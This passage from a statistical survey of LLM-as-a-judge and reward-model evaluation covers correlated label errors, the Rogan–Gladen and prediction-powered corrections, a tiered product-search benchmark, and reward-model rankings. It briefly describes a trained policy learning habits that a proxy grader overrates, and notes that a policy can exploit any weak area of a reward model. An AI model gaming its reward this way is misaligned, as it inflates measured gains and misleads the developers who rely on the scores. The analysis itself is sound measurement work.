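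Shared errors push agreement up. If $u$ is the share of pairs on which the grader and the label are both wrong, they are both right on a share $a + s - 1 + u$, so

$$\text{agreement} = a + s - 1 + 2u$$

In the example, independent errors give $u = 3\%$. If $u$ is 7.5%, agreement equals the grader's true accuracy of 80%. If the grader repeats every mistake in the labels, $u$ is 15% and agreement reaches 95%. Agreement therefore overstates accuracy whenever the grader is wrong on more than half of the mislabeled pairs. This can happen at realistic error correlations. Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, at which the 80% grader would agree with 82% of the labels.

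Shared errors can also reverse a ranking. A grader that is 75% accurate but shares most of the labels' mistakes ($u = 12\%$) scores 84%, compared with 71% for the better grader with independent errors. A score higher than the labels' accuracy clearly indicates shared errors, because independent errors can't produce one.

### When one proxy does several jobs

The same problem affects trained policies. Yao and colleagues, for example, evaluated some of their models with the same proxy they had used to train them. A proxy score combines true quality with the proxy's bias, and training on the proxy can raise both. If true quality rises by 2 points and the policy also learns a habit that the proxy overrates by 5 points, the measured gain is 7 points.

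On biographies, training on proxy labels raised the average FActScore of failing answers from 53.2 to 69.3, while training on GPT-4o's labels raised it to 65.9. The extra 3.4 points may reflect better biographies, a closer fit to what FActScore scores highly, or both. The gain from GPT-4o's labels is better evidence of real improvement because a different grader chose the pairs, though it isn't fully independent because FActScore also uses a language model to check facts.

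Accuracy doesn't solve the problem for biographies, because a biography counts as correct if its FActScore is above 0.9. Accuracy therefore has the same errors as FActScore. The cutoff also exaggerates small differences. A biography with 40 facts fails if Wikipedia supports 36 of them and passes if it supports 37.

Random errors in the score can let biographies pass the cutoff when they should fail. If these errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, a biography that deserves a score of 80% passes about one time in six, while one that deserves 60% almost never does. A policy whose biographies improve from 60% to 80% could therefore have more of them labeled "correct", even if none deserve to pass.

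### A changing group of wrong answers

Yao and colleagues' measure of wrongness has another weakness, which would remain even with a perfect proxy. They average the proxy score over wrong answers only, and training changes which answers are in that group. Suppose a policy answers ten questions before and after training:

| Answers | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Correct | Correct |
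| Four | 0.9 (nearly correct) | Correct |
| Four | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average of wrong answers | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Average of all answers, counting correct ones as 1 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

No answer got worse and four became correct, yet the average score of the wrong answers fell by half. Conversely, if a policy starts making small mistakes on questions it used to get right, the average score of its wrong answers may rise.

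This may have affected the results on Knowledge Crosswords, the puzzle with three blanks. Of the eight trained models, the one with the highest accuracy (62.7%) also had the lowest average score on its wrong answers (47.5%). If correct answers count as 1 and all answers are averaged, that model scores 80.4%, in the middle of the trained models' narrow range of 79.1% to 81.0%. The original model scores 76.2%. The change in which answers were wrong probably hid some improvement, since accuracy and the scores of wrong answers both rose on average. A developer can avoid the problem by averaging over all answers, or by comparing scores only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

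### A benchmark with gold, silver and bronze labels

Sorting a test set's labels into tiers can show how uncertain they are. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (Xue, Liu and Hu, 2026) does this for a benchmark of product searches released in September. Each pair is two products that a commercial search engine ranked next to each other for a real query. Models from three families (Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek) judged 23,000 pairs in both orders. A model's choice counted only if it chose the same product both times. Otherwise, it was recorded as abstaining.

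The researchers dropped 12,350 pairs on which all three judges abstained and 139 on which judges committed to different products. They labeled the remaining pairs gold if all three judges committed (1,843 pairs), silver if two did (4,445) and bronze if one did (4,223). A gold label means that three language models agreed, and the researchers did not have humans validate the labels.

They then tested rerankers, models that put search results in order. Every reranker scored 20 to 26 points lower on bronze than on gold. The table shows some of the results, in percent. The last column is a prediction, explained below the table.

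| System | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Bronze if only the labels were worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (language model, for reference) | 99.6 | 95.9 | 84.3 | 76 |
| ShopRanker-8B | 96.5 | 86.1 | 74.8 | 75 |
| Jina-m0 | 90.8 | 82.9 | 70.2 | 72 |
| BGE-large | 82.4 | 76.0 | 62.2 | 67 |
| BM25 (keyword matching) | 69.0 | 60.4 | 46.2 | 60 |

Bronze scores could be lower because the pairs are harder or because more of the labels are wrong. The agreement formula can test the second explanation. If every gold label is right and bronze pairs are no harder than gold pairs, ShopRanker-8B would still be 96.5% accurate on bronze, and its score of 74.8% would mean that only 77% of the bronze labels are right. The last column applies that 77% to the other systems.

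The predictions fit the results poorly. Independent label errors pull every score toward 50%, so the most accurate systems should lose the most. But BM25 lost 23 points instead of the predicted 9, and GLM-5.3 lost 15 instead of the predicted 23. BM25 also fell below 50%, which independent errors can't cause, although counting tied scores as errors could. So besides having label errors, bronze pairs seem to be harder, at least for the weaker systems.

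GLM-5.3's score also suggests that at least 84% of the bronze labels are right, if its errors are independent of the labels' errors. ShopRanker-8B's true accuracy on bronze would then be at most 86%, so harder pairs would explain at least 10 points of its 22-point drop. But Xue and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 may share preferences with the judges, which would inflate its score. They also had Claude Opus 5 judge 15 pairs from each tier without seeing the labels. It agreed with all the gold and silver labels and 13 of the 15 bronze ones, but with so small a sample, the true agreement rate on bronze could be anywhere from about 62% to 96%.

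The two explanations also overlap. On every bronze pair, two of the three judges found no consistent winner. If the products are equally good, the label is arbitrary and no system can reliably predict it. The published counts imply that Gemma alone decided more than 80% of the bronze labels, so the tier largely measures agreement with one model. Having people label a random sample from each tier would help separate difficulty from label error.

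Circularity is also a problem for the benchmark, because the Qwen and Gemma judges had labeled ShopRanker's training data. Xue and colleagues compared ShopRanker-8B's lead over Jina-m0 on two sets of silver and bronze pairs. The lead was 5.2 points on pairs where only the training judges had committed, and 2.9 points on pairs where DeepSeek, which had no role in training, had also committed or had decided alone. Some of the lead may therefore come from imitating the training judges, although the two sets also differ in their mix of silver and bronze.

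### Correcting a score with known error rates

When a judge marks single answers as correct or incorrect, a developer can adjust the overall score for the judge's errors without knowing which verdicts are wrong. Rogan and Gladen published this method in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

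Let $\theta$ be the true share of correct answers and $p$ the share that the judge accepts. The judge accepts correct answers at its true-positive rate and wrong ones at its false-positive rate, so

$$p = \theta\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\theta)\,\mathrm{FPR}, \qquad \theta = \frac{p - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

The denominator is Youden's index $J$. The example judge from the theory section accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If 20% of a model's answers are correct, the judge accepts 42%, and the correction gives $(0.42 - 0.30)/0.60 = 20\%$. This judge's raw score overstates true accuracy below 75% and understates it above 75%. It also shrinks differences, so a rise in true accuracy from 20% to 40% raises the raw score only from 42% to 54%.

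Developers have to estimate the two error rates from gold labels, which adds uncertainty. With 1,000 verdicts, the usual 95% interval around the raw score is about ±3 points, far too narrow to include the true 20%. With gold labels on 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the interval around the corrected score is about ±13 points. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, because most of the model's answers are wrong. Lee and colleagues therefore propose using a small pilot sample to decide how to divide the gold labels between correct and wrong answers. In this example, their rule would put about 140 of the 200 labels on wrong answers and narrow the interval to about ±12 points.

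They also tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They used a tenth of the votes to estimate GPT-4.1-mini's error rates as a judge and the rest to check the result. The correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

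### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the gold-minus-silver correction from the previous section to a test score. Suppose the judge accepts 42% of all answers. In a random sample of 200, it accepts 43% and people accept 21%. The judge's rate on the sample is 22 points higher than people's, so the corrected score is $42 - 22 = 20\%$.

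A later version, PPI++, controls how much the estimate relies on the judge:

$$\hat\theta = \bar z + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average gold label in the sample, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the judge's acceptance rates on all the answers and on the sample. $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method, and $\lambda = 0$ uses only the gold labels. PPI++ uses the value that makes the estimate most precise, which is about 0.39 for this judge.

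The next table compares the methods for the same judge, with 200 randomly chosen gold labels, unlimited verdicts and a true accuracy of 20%. The standard errors are calculated from the formulas.

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | 2.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.3 |
| PPI++ | 2.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.1 |

With a judge this inaccurate, two of the three corrections give less precise estimates than ignoring the judge would. PPI++ has the advantage here, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* also found it more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen method.

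#### How many gold labels a judge can save

The savings depend on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels. With unlimited verdicts and the best $\lambda$, $m$ gold labels give the same precision as

$$\frac{m}{1-\rho^2}$$

gold labels would give alone. For the judge in the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.24, so 200 gold labels do the work of about 262. If half of a model's answers are correct, a judge that is 80% accurate on both correct and wrong answers makes each gold label worth 1.6, and one that is 90% accurate makes it worth 2.8. Unlimited verdicts can't raise these figures, because the gold sample still has to reveal the judge's bias.

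The Rogan–Gladen method is more precise than gold labels alone only if $\rho^2$ is above one half. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers must therefore be more than 85.4% accurate, even in the most favorable case, where half of the model's answers are correct. A judge that is 90% accurate helps only if the model's true accuracy is between 17% and 83%.

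None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini met it. Whether a judge saves human work therefore depends on the task as well as the judge.

### Comparing two models

Prediction-powered inference requires gold labels that are representative of the answers under test. Suppose a developer reuses gold labels from an older model that got half its answers right, and the judge accepts 60% of those answers. The correction would then be −10 points, and the new model's 42% would become 32% instead of 20%. The Rogan–Gladen method would still give 20% if the judge's error rates are the same for both models.

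That condition can fail because, as described earlier, a judge may accept far more wrong answers from a stronger model. Suppose two models are both 50% accurate, and a judge accepts 90% of the correct answers from each, but 30% of the wrong answers from one and 40% from the other. Their raw scores are then 60% and 65%. Correcting both with the error rates measured on the 60% model gives 50% and 58%. The gap should be zero, but the correction widens it from 5 points to about 8 because it divides by $J = 0.6$. With $J = 0.2$, it would multiply the gap by five.

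*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this in real data. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
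| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate gold samples | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the judge's raw verdicts put it well behind Qwen, and the shared correction made the error much larger. The judge's $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so its verdicts on Gemma were nearly uninformative. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, and its interval excluded the true value.

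Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, sharing error rates across models is hard to defend. An interval that includes zero isn't enough to justify sharing them. In mathematics, the interval included zero, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear but false lead. Fiedler also recommends stating whether a score is raw or corrected, how many gold labels the correction used, and which sources of uncertainty the interval covers. If $J$ is low, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than searching for the correction with the most favorable result.

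### Does ranking accuracy predict training results?

Developers often choose a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of labeled pairs it puts in the right order. Even with perfect labels, ranking accuracy would be useful for this choice only if more accurate reward models also led to better policies.

Frick and colleagues tested this in 2024 with nine reward models. Each one scored 16 answers by Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers built preference pairs from the scores. They trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with DPO, then collected 12,190 votes from Chatbot Arena users who didn't know which model they were judging.

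The original Llama had a rating of 1178, and the trained copies ranged from 1172 to 1216. Five improved, and the other four fell below the original by less than the margin of error. Larger reward models did not reliably produce better copies. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated copy, and a 7-billion-parameter model produced a higher-rated copy than a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family (1204 against 1173).

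Accuracy on human preference pairs best predicted these ratings, with a correlation of 0.77 for the new benchmark. Scores on RewardBench, the older benchmark, were negatively correlated with the ratings. A reward model's results in its weakest categories tended to predict the ratings better than its average did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area.

With only nine reward models, the 0.77 correlation is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures, and the highest correlation among many tends to be an overestimate. Both the benchmark labels and the final ratings came from Chatbot Arena votes, so the result shows that agreement with these users predicts their later votes, not that it predicts correctness.

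Shang and colleagues found much weaker correlations, below 0.4, with the policy-gradient training described earlier. They used the same stand-in for the truth to measure ranking accuracy and to evaluate the policies, which should normally make the two agree more. The pattern was similar when they used a different reward model as the truth, and when a GPT judge compared the policies' answers.

The two studies use different training methods, reward models and measures of success, so they don't show which difference matters most. One likely factor is the size of the score gaps, which ranking accuracy doesn't measure. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that policy-gradient training is slow when a reward model gives a policy's answers nearly equal scores. A reward model that scores every correct answer 0.51 and every wrong one 0.50 has perfect ranking accuracy and would produce perfect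 labels for ordinary DPO, but it gives a policy very little to learn from in policy-gradient training.
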